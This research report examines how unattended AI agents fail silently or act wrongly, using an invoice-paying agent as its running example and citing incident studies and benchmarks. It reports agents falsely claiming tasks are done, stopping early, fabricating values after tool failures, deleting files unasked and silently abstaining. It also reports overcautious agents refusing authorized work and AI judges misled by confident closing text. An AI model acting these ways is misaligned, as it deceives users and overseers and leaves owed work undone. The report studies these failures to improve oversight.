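# Silent inaction and wrong action in unattended AI agents, and their effect on human oversight

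## What counts as silent inaction, wrong action and oversight

An unattended AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tools, such as an email account or a payment system, while nobody watches each step. It may run overnight or on a schedule, and its user looks at the results later, if at all. In this report, silent inaction means that the agent fails to do something it should have done and no usable signal of this reaches a person. A wrong action means that the agent does something it should not have done, or does the right thing to the wrong target.

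One claim is that silent inaction by these agents is common and mostly goes unnoticed, so users overestimate how dependable the agent is, stop checking its work, and then miss a rarer wrong action. The claim draws on older research about pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic systems. Whether it holds for AI agents depends on several separate facts about agents and about people. These facts are easy to confuse because "omission", "commission" and "silent failure" mean different things in different fields.

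### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm gives an agent ten supplier invoices a day. The agent reads each invoice, matches it against a purchase order, pays it through the bank and leaves a summary for the owner. One day it pays nine, and the summary does not mention the tenth. Some weeks later it makes ten payments, but one goes to a company whose name resembles the right supplier's. The first failure is silent inaction, and the second is wrong action. The owner could find either failure by comparing the invoices with the bank statement, but not by reading the summary.

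Companies already sell agents for this work. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes software that extracts data from invoices, matches them to purchase orders and executes payouts, and that asks for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. The software can therefore pay an invoice within those limits without anyone looking at it. The finance platform BILL added agent features in October that help protect against payment errors, according to *BILL Unveils New Agentic Capabilities for Finance Teams* (Bramwell, 2026). Very small firms are customers too. Mukherjee (2026) wrote *How to use AI agents to handle marketing, meetings, invoices, and inventory* for people who run a business alone.

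Yoav Shoham, a cofounder of AI21 Labs, told Fortune (2026) in February that agents did best on low-risk, loosely defined tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight for interesting tidbits. Paying suppliers meets none of these conditions. A July report in Fortune (2026) on agents that run unsupervised for hours covered both silent inaction and wrong action. It warned that no human is there to notice a skipped step, and it relayed complaints from several developers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files without being told to.

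### The agent's error and the user's error

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, uses "omission" and "commission" for errors that the person makes. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs with software that sometimes gave wrong advice. Missing a real prescribing mistake was an omission error, and withholding a safe drug because of a false alert was a commission error. An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, also counts it as a commission error when people wrongly follow an automated "directive or announcement", which would include an agent's report of "done".

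Computer scientists apply the same two words to machines. In *The Fault Detection Problem*, a networked computer has a commission fault when it sends messages that a correct one would not send, and an omission fault when it fails to send messages that a correct one would. By that usage, the skipped invoice is an omission and the wrong payment is a commission, whatever the owner does. From here on, this report uses "omission error" and "commission error" only for the user's errors.

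| What the agent did | What the owner saw | What the owner did | The owner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped an invoice | Nothing about it | Did not notice | Omission |
| Paid the wrong supplier | Nothing about it | Did not notice | Omission |
| Either of these | A false report of "done" | Acted on it, for example by recording all ten invoices as paid | Commission |

The user's error thus depends on what the user saw and did, not just on how the agent failed. Agents do sometimes report work as done when it is not. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and extracted 6,623 failures, of which 679 involved an agent misreporting its own actions. In one account, a user discovered that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported that it had. These counts include only failures that users noticed and posted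 about.

Users also make some errors that the automation did not cause. The students in the prescribing experiment missed the real mistake in 49.1% of scenarios without software, and in 77.8% when the software was running but failed to flag it. Only the difference, 28.7 percentage points, can be attributed to the software. Owners who pay bills by hand also lose some invoices, so a fair test of the claim about agents needs to include them for comparison.

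### Silence and inaction

An agent that cannot match an invoice to a purchase order may leave it unpaid and write to the owner to explain. This is inaction with a signal, and it is often what the owner wants. If the agent leaves the invoice unpaid without telling the owner, that is silent inaction. Wrong actions can also come with or without a signal. The agent may pay the wrong supplier and pass on the bank's warning that the name and account do not match, or it may pay the wrong supplier with no warning from anyone.

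A signal can also come too late to help. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) separates errors that nothing marked as wrong from visible failures that leave no time to step in. The accountancy body ICAEW reported a case of the second kind, in which the company founder Jeremy Crane was monitoring a coding agent when it deleted his data, and he could do nothing about it.

This report counts a failure as silent if its error signal never reached a human in a form that the human could act on. The standard comes from Wu (2026), *When Errors Become Narratives*, which looked for such failures in eight weeks of incidents in one personal-assistant system. In one incident, a component switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the change, but the failure was still silent because nobody read the log entry. Wu also coined "fail-plausible" for a failure that an AI system turns into fluent,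 believable and false output. In one case, an error page leaked into a model's input and the user received an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened.

Other researchers define silent failure differently, which affects how their numbers should be read. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) call a run a silent failure if the agent misses its goal without an error or a crash. They replayed 596 failed runs from simulated airline and retail customer service, looking for a step that had made the goal unreachable. They could verify one in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. The share was about 2% in retail and nearly 40% in airline. They class the other 530 failures as omissions, but not all of these are silent inaction, because many ended with the agent openly handing the task to a human. A person who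 reads such a message knows that the work is not done, even though no error code appeared.

Hedged answers are a middle case because they give some warning, but its value depends on whether the reader recognizes it. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs in which an agent's database query came back empty without an error. Most of the final answers included some caution. In 28% the agent told the user flatly and wrongly that nothing existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

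### Why engineers like components that stop

Engineers often prefer a component that does nothing when it breaks to one that carries on wrongly. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) distinguishes availability, which is doing the right thing in time, from reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing. A skipped invoice harms availability and a wrong payment harms reliability. Gray advised building systems from "fail-fast" modules, which either work properly or stop. A spare can take over from a stopped module, but a faulty module that keeps running passes its errors to every part that uses its output.

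This preference for halting over wrong action assumes that others can detect the halt. In Schneider's 1984 paper *Byzantine Generals in Action*, a "fail-stop" processor must halt instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see, let the others detect that it has halted, and keep some data in storage that survives the failure, so that another processor can pick up the task. Schneider states that halting alone is not enough for a system that has to deliver results on time. Gray likewise wanted each module either to signal its failure or to send a regular "I AM ALIVE" message, now called a heartbeat, whose absence reveals a stoppage.

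Gray's formula for availability shows how much detection matters. It divides the mean time between failures by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair, which has to include the time it takes someone to notice the failure. Suppose the invoice agent stalls after every 100 days of running. If the owner hears of it at once and restarts the agent within the hour, availability is 99.96%. If the owner hears of the same fault only after 30 days, when a supplier complains, availability falls to about 77%.

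Stopping on an error also requires a way to detect it. To survive one internal fault, Schneider's design runs the same program on two processors, keeps the data on three more, and halts when the two programs' write requests differ. An ordinary AI agent has no second copy to compare its output against, so if it misreads a supplier's name, the error goes undetected and the payment goes out.

The word "silent" also has different meanings in different fields. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) describes a "fail-silent" node, which works correctly or stops once it detects an internal failure. Engineers consider this property desirable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al.) reserves "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, such as an agent that crashes at midnight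 and sends no summary. In papers on AI agents, the phrase describes a different case, such as an agent that sends a cheerful summary with one invoice missing. This second failure is harder to catch, since a missing summary at least alerts an owner who was expecting one. A heartbeat would not reveal it either, because it shows that the agent is running, and the agent was running when it skipped the invoice.

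Stopping can also cause harm. Avizienis et al. call a system "fail-safe" only if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A late payment for printer paper is minor, but skipping the invoice for the firm's fire insurance premium could cost more than most wrong payments.

### What oversight means

A person can feel careful and act carefully but still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) describes a study in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained planted defects that the supplied tests did not catch. The study measured three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is the user's own rating of how thorough and successful their checking was. Behavioral oversight is visible checking, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight means finding and fixing the planted defect,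 which users did in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. The claim about unattended agents concerns effective oversight, so a survey of how vigilant users feel cannot test it.

Complacency is a more disputed word. Here it means checking automation less than its real failure rate and the seriousness of its failures warrant. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found no general agreement on a definition, and reported Neville Moray's objection that the word blames operators for what are often faults of the tool. Other researchers they cite argue that busy people knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save attention for other work. Their argument has merit, because if a full check takes the owner half an hour and a missed invoice costs a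 small late fee, checking once a week may be sensible. A fall in checking is therefore not enough to show complacency without knowing how often failures happen and how serious they are.

### The claim in four links

The claim is a chain, and each link could turn out to be false while the others hold.

1. Quiet failures go unnoticed. The figure that matters is the notice rate, the share of an agent's failures that its user finds out about. A high notice rate would refute this link. Incident reports cannot supply the figure. Wu found that a person reading the output had caught roughly 70% of the silent failures in his system, but his collection holds only failures that somebody eventually caught. The 70% therefore describes how discoveries came about and leaves out whatever nobody discovered. Measuring the notice rate takes planted failures, or an independent record such as the bank statement.

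2. The user overrates the agent. Say the agent skips one invoice in 50, or one a week. After ten weeks it has skipped ten out of 500, a rate of 2%. An owner who has found two of them, and who judges only by what has come to light, will put the rate at 0.4%. The link fails if owners in this position give estimates near 2% or above, perhaps because they assume that there are problems they have not seen, or because one bad discovery weighs heavily with them.

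3. The user checks less. One of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed put it this way: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites work in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But people also check less when an agent really is good, or when they are short of time. A proper test would hold the true failure rate fixed and vary only how many failures users get to see. If both groups then checked equally often, the link would be broken. It also breaks wherever an accountant or a regulation fixes the amount of checking.

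4. A wrong action is missed. This link fails if people who check rarely catch as many wrong actions as people who check often. That could happen because a wrong payment surfaces by itself, when the supplier who was owed the money complains. It could also happen because checking was never much use: the programmers in the planted-defect experiment missed 43 of 71 defects while sitting in front of the code. Mittal and colleagues do report that 73 experienced users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, which favors the link, though a rating is only an opinion about noticing. The kind of check matters as well. An owner who counts payments each evening will spot the skipped invoice, because nine payments went out for ten invoices. On the day of the wrong payment the count is ten for ten, so an owner who has given up counting has lost no protection against that error.

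## How unattended agents come to do nothing without saying so

An agent can leave an invoice unpaid for several reasons. The scheduled job may never start, or an error may get lost between two programs. A permission system may refuse the payment when nobody is there to approve it. The agent may stop before finishing the work, or deliberately hold back without saying so. The owner sees much the same thing in every case. But the causes lie in different parts of the system, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about the others.

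### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

Wu recorded many such failures in a personal assistant that had run on a single Mac since early March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs gathered notes and articles, processed them with language models and sent digests to the user over messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu wrote full accounts of 22 incidents in which the system was failing but every automatic indicator showed no fault. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its rules and settings, which kept passing during most of the incidents. The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

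Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice. He had earlier sorted them by which job failed, but he dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Length of silence |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or an app behaved in a way nobody expected | 1 | Hours to weeks |
| The code assumed a setup or an input that the live system did not have | 4 | Days |
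| A component discarded the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | Hours to days |
| A language model turned the error into believable false output | 4 | Hours to days |
| Nobody carried out a required step, or the diagnostic tools could not see the fault | 8 | Up to 60 days |

People caught roughly 70% of the cases by reading the output, and their first clue was often a vague impression such as "this digest looks shallow". Tests caught almost none of the failures, partly because a failure that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Wu began to spend 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, and he kept finding faults that the automatic checks had missed. He estimates that silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair. Nearly all of the repair time in Gray's formula for availability would therefore be time when nobody knew anything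 was wrong.

### Jobs that never start

One of the eight incidents in the largest class concerned a daily analysis job that never ran. The code was complete, it had passed its tests, and the job appeared in the system's register. But somebody had to remember to add a line to the crontab, the file that lists which programs a computer should start and when, and nobody did. A checking script could have revealed the gap, but it searched for only one of two possible warnings. The script for installing crontab lines reported success even when the computer had rejected the change. The programs that scan logs for errors also missed the problem, because a job that never runs writes no log.

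Commercial schedulers can also miss runs. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users schedule tasks on their own computers or on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, a local task does not run if the computer is asleep at the scheduled time. When the computer wakes, the app starts one catch-up run for the latest missed time and discards the older ones, so a daily task that missed six days runs once. An agent meant to pay each day's invoices would leave five days' worth unpaid unless its instructions included checking earlier days. The app shows a notification when a catch-up run starts and lists skipped runs on a history page, with the reason for each.

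According to Anthropic, tasks on its servers depend on a connection to GitHub, the code-hosting site. If that connection expires, the task skips its runs, and after 72 hours it turns off. A run that does start can achieve nothing and still be labelled "Succeeded", which means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. To find blocked network requests or unfinished work, the user has to open and read the run's transcript. If nobody opens the history page or the transcript, the problem can go unnoticed, as it did in Wu's five-day incident, when nobody read the log entry.

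### Errors lost between components

Agents depend on chains of programs, and each program can drop part of an error message before passing it on. Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because the daytime jobs had used up the free allowance of a backup model provider. The provider's reply included this explanation, but one program wrapped it in a general error, the next never read the contents, and a third kept only the code and its standard label. An alert reached the user but gave him nothing to act on, so Wu counted the failure as silent. He concedes that other people might classify two or three such incidents differently.

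Sometimes an agent receives no error message when a request goes wrong. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. They sent each database requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Eleven of the 15 responded to at least one such mistake with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Of the 14 databases on which they could test page limits, six returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. Similarly, if an invoice agent requests 200 unpaid invoices from a system that returns at most 100 at a time, it may pay those 100 and report that it has finished.

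Dip and colleagues also examined what agents do when a warning does reach them. They gave seven openly available models counting tasks and made the database ignore part of each request. With no safeguard, the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. When the surrounding software detected the inconsistency and warned them, the rate fell only to 70.1%. The agents registered the warning to some extent, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, but they mentioned it in only 40% of their wrong answers. In the rest, the agent itself failed to report the error. Adding a sentence to the instructions to allow the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% between models.

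The longest silent failure in Wu's collection shows how the same problem can hinder an investigation. Backups to an external drive failed with a permission error for 60 days. Over several weeks, Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including faulty file ownership and a loose connection. The cause was a macOS privacy feature that denies disk access to programs started by the scheduler. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu has since changed the tools to mark "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

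### The muted assistant and the invented crisis

Two of Wu's incidents are worth following step by step, because in both of them most of the components worked as designed.

The first incident began when the agent finished dealing with an alert and saved a note named HEARTBEAT.md, saying that the task was complete. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but the software that ran the agent reserved that name for a control file. Any text in that file switched on a routine that instructed the model to reply with a short acknowledgment code when nothing needed attention. The model then answered every message from the user with that code. The gateway that sent messages out was built to remove the code before delivery, because users didn't need to see it. This left the replies empty, and the user received no answers for 13 hours. Wu's remedy was to intercept any attempt by the agent to write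 to a file that has a special meaning for the system.

The second incident produced the invented crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sequence was as follows.

1. A nightly job was looking for common themes in about 290 saved notes. One note contained a malformed character from a web page.
2. The character made the program fail halfway through writing a request to a language model. The receiving program rejected the incomplete request with an error.
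3. A logging function printed the error to the channel from which the job collected its results. The job therefore stored the error text as if it were material drawn from the notes.
4. A second model call received the stored material with an instruction to find connections. It interpreted the error messages as signs of trouble at a technology platform and wrote a confident analysis.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

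Wu's most important repair changed a few characters to send diagnostic messages to a separate error channel. He classes the incident and three others as fail-plausible. In one of the others, the model call for a weekly review failed, and a backup routine filled the review with leftover headings and recorded in a status file that the model had run. The result looked ordinary enough to pass a casual reading for weeks. This silent inaction was especially hard to spot because the user expected a review and received one.

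### What the defences caught

Two days after Wu fixed a missing line in one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. He therefore began to turn each lesson into a general rule, then write a program that searched all of the code for violations. He tested safeguards by breaking the system on purpose and watching whether they responded. One such test revealed that 67 of his checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. To prevent fabricated reports, he labelled the origin of material before it reached a model and added explicit prohibitions to the models' instructions. In one job, the kinds of fabrication he targeted fell by 53% to 92%.

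Partway through the study, he reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks in place before each incident would not have fully prevented any of them, though they could have given partial warning of two. The guards added afterwards would fully or largely prevent the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. In 12 cases, the earlier checks had failed because nobody had thought to test for that kind of problem.

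The score of zero makes the earlier checks look worse than they were, because the collection included only incidents that had got past them and left out any they prevented. The score of 13 rests on the operators' opinion of their own guards, and a failure that recurred silently would not have appeared in the records. Still, the two results together suggest that checks written after a failure are good at catching that failure again but poor at catching new ones.

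The rest of the study has similar limits. It covers one system on one computer, so the frequencies may not generalize to other agents. Wu and Claude, the Anthropic model that helped him build the system and write the accounts, classified the incidents without an independent judge. Failures still silent in June are missing, so the longest silence may have been more than 60 days. Wu also suggests that he may be an unusually attentive user. If so, his experience makes the first link of the claim more plausible, because a less attentive owner would presumably have found fewer of these failures, and later.

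### When permission is refused and nobody is there

Coding agents often ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. This protects the user, but it also means the user can't leave a long task unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it judges to be dangerous. This section considers what the agent does after a block, and leaves how well classifiers and people make such judgments to a later section.

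After a single block, the run continues. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent is expected to look for a safer method. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some blocks are mistakes, and that long tasks would rarely finish if each mistake ended the run. In a test on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions overnight would run into about four mistaken blocks. The agent usually finds another way to do the blocked step, but if there is none, the step stays undone.

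After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code in an attended session goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's current documentation. A scheduled task on Anthropic's servers also asks for approval, but the request waits until somebody opens the session and answers it. If the task reaches the threshold at one in the morning, it may make no progress until its owner wakes up. Local scheduled tasks can also stall on approval requests.

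A run launched from a script usually has no way to ask anyone. In that case the blocked action does not happen, and Claude Code lets the agent keep working. In the design Anthropic first described, an unattended run ended when it reached the threshold. That was closer to Gray's fail-fast module, because another program can detect that a process has ended. The newer behavior lets the agent complete whatever else it can, which is useful if one payment out of ten is blocked. But the owner learns about the missing payment only if the agent mentions it at the end or somebody reads the transcript.

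Some settings leave the agent with even fewer ways to raise a problem. A scripted run with no chosen permission mode now blocks every action that would need approval, unless the user has approved it in advance. Another mode, which Anthropic suggests for automated pipelines, blocks such actions and also disables the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions. An invoice agent in this mode could be unable to make a payment or ask about it, and would then be able to report the problem only in its final summary.

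### Stopping early

An agent normally works in a loop. The model requests an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model requests the next action. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports that several common agent frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, end the run when the model produces text without requesting another action. This rule does not check whether the task is complete. If a model wrote "I will now pay the remaining invoices" but requested no payment, the run would end with the invoices unpaid.

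Models can stop long tasks well before finishing them. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 195 of 1,050 tasks built from many smaller steps. In 746 of its 855 failures, the run ended because the agent submitted a final answer. In one document task, it had finished 11 of 81 required pages and used only 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool attempts. On the longest tasks, 83.0% of the failed final answers from Google's Gemini came with less than a quarter of the goals complete and more than half of the allowance unused. The software around the model makes a large difference. In a separate set of 50 finance tasks, the number of unsuccessful final answers from GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38 to eight when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

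*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested the stopping rule more directly. Each run began with the work incomplete but still possible to finish. The controller is the part of the software that decides when to end a run. An ordinary controller stopped without justification in 40 of 66 runs. One that required evidence of completion never did, though it had drawbacks of its own.

Stopping early is silent inaction only if the user gets no usable notice of it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to carry out a research project but stopped after about 65 seconds, having written a hypothesis and run no experiments. In its last message, the agent said it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. A person at the keyboard could have told it to continue, but someone who had left it to run overnight would have found the message in the morning, after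 the agent had been idle for hours.

Other final messages are false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the records show otherwise. Of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 ended in failure. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failures in the airline setting and 48% in the retail setting, but in only 3% in a telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can verify them, but there was only one such setting, and Advani does not treat the contrast as proof. Rates also differed widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

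These figures include wrong actions as well as silent inaction, because a conversation counted as a failure whenever the final records differed from the correct ones. Advani's second set of data shows inaction more clearly. It comes from AppWorld, a test in which older models such as GPT-4o handled email, payments and shopping. The agent recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs where it recorded any outcome. Typically, it looked up information repeatedly, changed nothing, and then marked the task as done. In another 3,120 runs, the agent stopped without recording an outcome.

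### Holding back on purpose

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents can recognize when they should not act. Their benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change. In the first, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the second, it should not go ahead because, for example, a detail is missing, two instructions conflict or an essential tool fails. To pass, the agent has to act in the first task and explicitly refuse or ask for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

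For tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent declined in its final message. The agent passes the second task in a pair only if it didn't take the action and said that it was declining. About half of the tasks are only requests for information, so there is no critical action to check and the result depends on the language model's judgment of the message.

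The test covered 17 models, all available by May 2026. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted but only 59.1% of the time when they should have held back, and being good at completing tasks did not make a model better at declining them.

In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it took no critical action but did not refuse or ask a question either. Liu and colleagues call this implicit abstention, a silent halt that gives the user nothing to act on. Kimi K2.5 did this in 37.6% of its runs. In 19.7% of all the runs the agent went ahead with no objection, and in 2.6% it took the action and then claimed to have held back. Silent halts were therefore somewhat less common than going ahead wrongly, contrary to the claim about unattended agents. But every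 task in the test contained a reason not to act. Ordinary work contains fewer such reasons, so the test cannot show which kind of failure is more common there.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that developers have trained and tested agents in ways that discourage them from pausing when they should. Most benchmarks reward completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail may get lucky and score a point, while one that stops to ask may get nothing. They cite an observation that some graders give the same score of zero to a web agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They call the resulting tendency to proceed without justification "compliance bias".

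As an alternative, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose informed abstention. Before each action, software outside the model checks whether the required details are present, whether the agent has confirmed the facts on which the action depends, and whether the user has authorized the action. If something is missing, the software blocks the action and reports what is missing. The agent then asks for the detail, makes one limited attempt to verify the fact, or hands the decision to a person. The software also records the pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this record essential because an agent that has stopped for a good reason looks the same from outside as one that has crashed.

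An agent made more cautious might interrupt constantly or refuse legitimate work. One test of this gave seven models 120 simulated tasks that they should not carry out as given and 24 that the user had properly authorized. When instructed to be careful, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorized tasks, down from 19 without the instruction. External checks blocked between 87.5% and 90.8% of the unsafe actions and allowed between 75% and 91.7% of the authorized ones. They also gave a reason for every block, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, without the checks, named the missing condition in only about half of its refusals. The evidence is preliminary because all the tasks came from two simulated workplaces and, with only 24 authorized tasks, a single task changes the share allowed by about four percentage points.

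An unattended agent also needs somebody to receive its questions. While its owner is asleep, it can verify a fact by itself but cannot get a missing detail or an approval from them. If it leaves an invoice unpaid, a message naming the invoice and the reason would turn silent inaction into a delay the owner can see and correct, provided the software delivers the message somewhere the owner will look.

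## How agents do the wrong thing without raising an error

Software usually raises an error when it cannot carry out an instruction. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the bank can still make the payment, because the account exists and the firm has enough money. The bank reports success, and the agent's summary lists the payment as completed.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) studies agents that build three-dimensional objects in design software. It counts a failure as silent when the object is valid and can be displayed, the agent reports that it has finished, and the object fails a check against what the user wanted. A bracket with a hole in the wrong place could meet all three conditions. A file that will not open does not count, because the user can see that something is wrong.

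A second AI model that reads the record of the work may also miss the problem. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Even with the full task description, no model scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means perfectly separating real successes from false ones. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

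Some wrong actions start from a value that the agent made up. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value anyway, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply reported the failure. When it did, the agents were honest about it. Dip and colleagues found warnings much less effective, but the database in their test had returned data that looked usable.

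Errors can also build up over a series of tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of opposite editing tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was an error. After 20 tasks, even the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

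About 80% of this damage came from a few pairs of tasks that each lowered the document's score by at least ten percentage points. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 14% of runs had such a drop within the first two tasks and 55% within 20, so an owner who checked only the first results would usually have found nothing seriously wrong. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and scores were rising fast. The average score after 20 tasks was 14.7% for GPT-4o and 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later.

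### An edit that lands on the wrong line

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often an action takes effect in the wrong place. The study fixed the correct result of each action in advance, so every trial had one of three outcomes:

- A success: the action has the intended effect.
- A clean failure: the action does not take effect, and the agent receives a message that it can respond to.
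- A silent failure: the action takes effect, but the result is not the intended one and no error appears.

A clean failure alerts the agent but not necessarily its user. If the agent then gives up without mentioning the problem, the result is silent inaction.

To see how a silent failure happens, suppose a coding agent maintains the Python program that pays a firm's invoices. It reads the file and finds these lines:

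```
11  currency = "EUR"
12  payment_limit = 5000
```

To lower the payment limit in a Python file from 5,000 to 500, an agent sends the instruction "replace line 12 with payment_limit = 500". Before the edit arrives, a colleague adds a comment at the top of the file, which moves every line down by one. The edit overwrites the currency setting, which is now on line 12, and leaves the old limit on line 13. Python uses the later of the two values, so the limit is still 5,000. The editing tool reports success because it replaced line 12 as instructed.

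If the agent had instead quoted the text it wanted to replace, the tool would have found the line in its new position. If the colleague had changed the limit itself, the quoted text would have matched nothing and the edit would have failed without changing the file.

Althoubi shifted lines or changed the indentation in 224 real Python files, then tested these methods on them with 640 edits. The trials missing from the table below were all clean failures.

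| How the edit finds its target | Correct after the file changed | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Surrounding lines quoted as context | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |

When lines shifted by just one, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that relied on exact matching also failed often, because new indentation meant the quoted text no longer matched, but they always failed cleanly. Edits that named a function to replace hit the wrong one in 12.7% of cases, even though the file had not changed, because two functions had the same name.

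The zeros in the table also depend on the tool rejecting an edit when the quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi had the tool use the first match instead, exact matching produced silent failures in 2.0% of trials. Silent failures with approximate matching rose to 39.3% when one edit changed several places in a file, because each quoted piece was shorter.

### What checks before an action can catch

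Althoubi built a safeguard that refuses an edit when it cannot clearly identify the text to change. It requires a minimum amount of quoted text and looks for a single match, either exact or differing only in spacing. If there is none, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity score is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 higher than the next-best candidate's. In 8,320 trials, it allowed one silent failure.

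The safeguard also refused many edits that would have worked. On changed files, it placed 51% of single edits correctly, compared with 98% for approximate matching. A refusal does little harm if the agent rereads the file and tries again, but it does more if the agent stops there while its user is asleep.

A second safeguard checked shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. It tested whether each command was well formed, whether the program it named existed, and whether that program accepted the options given. Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Each check typically took under 3 milliseconds.

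Checking a command's form and whether its program exists caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. But a computer would normally reject those commands with an error, so catching them early does little to prevent silent failures. Checking options helps more, because a wrong option may make a program do something slightly different from what the agent intended. This check also produced all the false alarms, because the safeguard took its list of valid options from help pages and the list was incomplete.

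Allowing one ambiguous kind of option cut the false alarms to 7.0% and missed no additional errors. But none of the invalid commands in the test contained an error of that kind, so the test could not measure how many errors the change would miss in practice. Althoubi suggests blocking only malformed commands and missing programs, and warning about suspicious options. Valid commands would then never be blocked, though 7.0% would trigger a warning.

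The study shows what happens when a file has changed or a command is invalid, but not how often real agents get into these situations. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits written by an actual model, and all of them were valid.

These checks also don't test whether an action is a good idea. A similar check on payments could confirm that an account number exists and still let through a payment to the wrong supplier. An action can also be valid and requested but come too early. Liu and colleagues describe agents that were asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agents cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat was available. They reported this honestly, but the user had already lost the original flight.

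### Prohibitions that fade in long sessions

Users often try to prevent wrong actions by giving the agent a rule, such as "never pay a new account without asking". Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether agents keep following such rules as a session gets longer. Gamage calls prohibitions "omission constraints" and requirements "commission constraints". Breaking a prohibition is a wrong action as this report uses the term.

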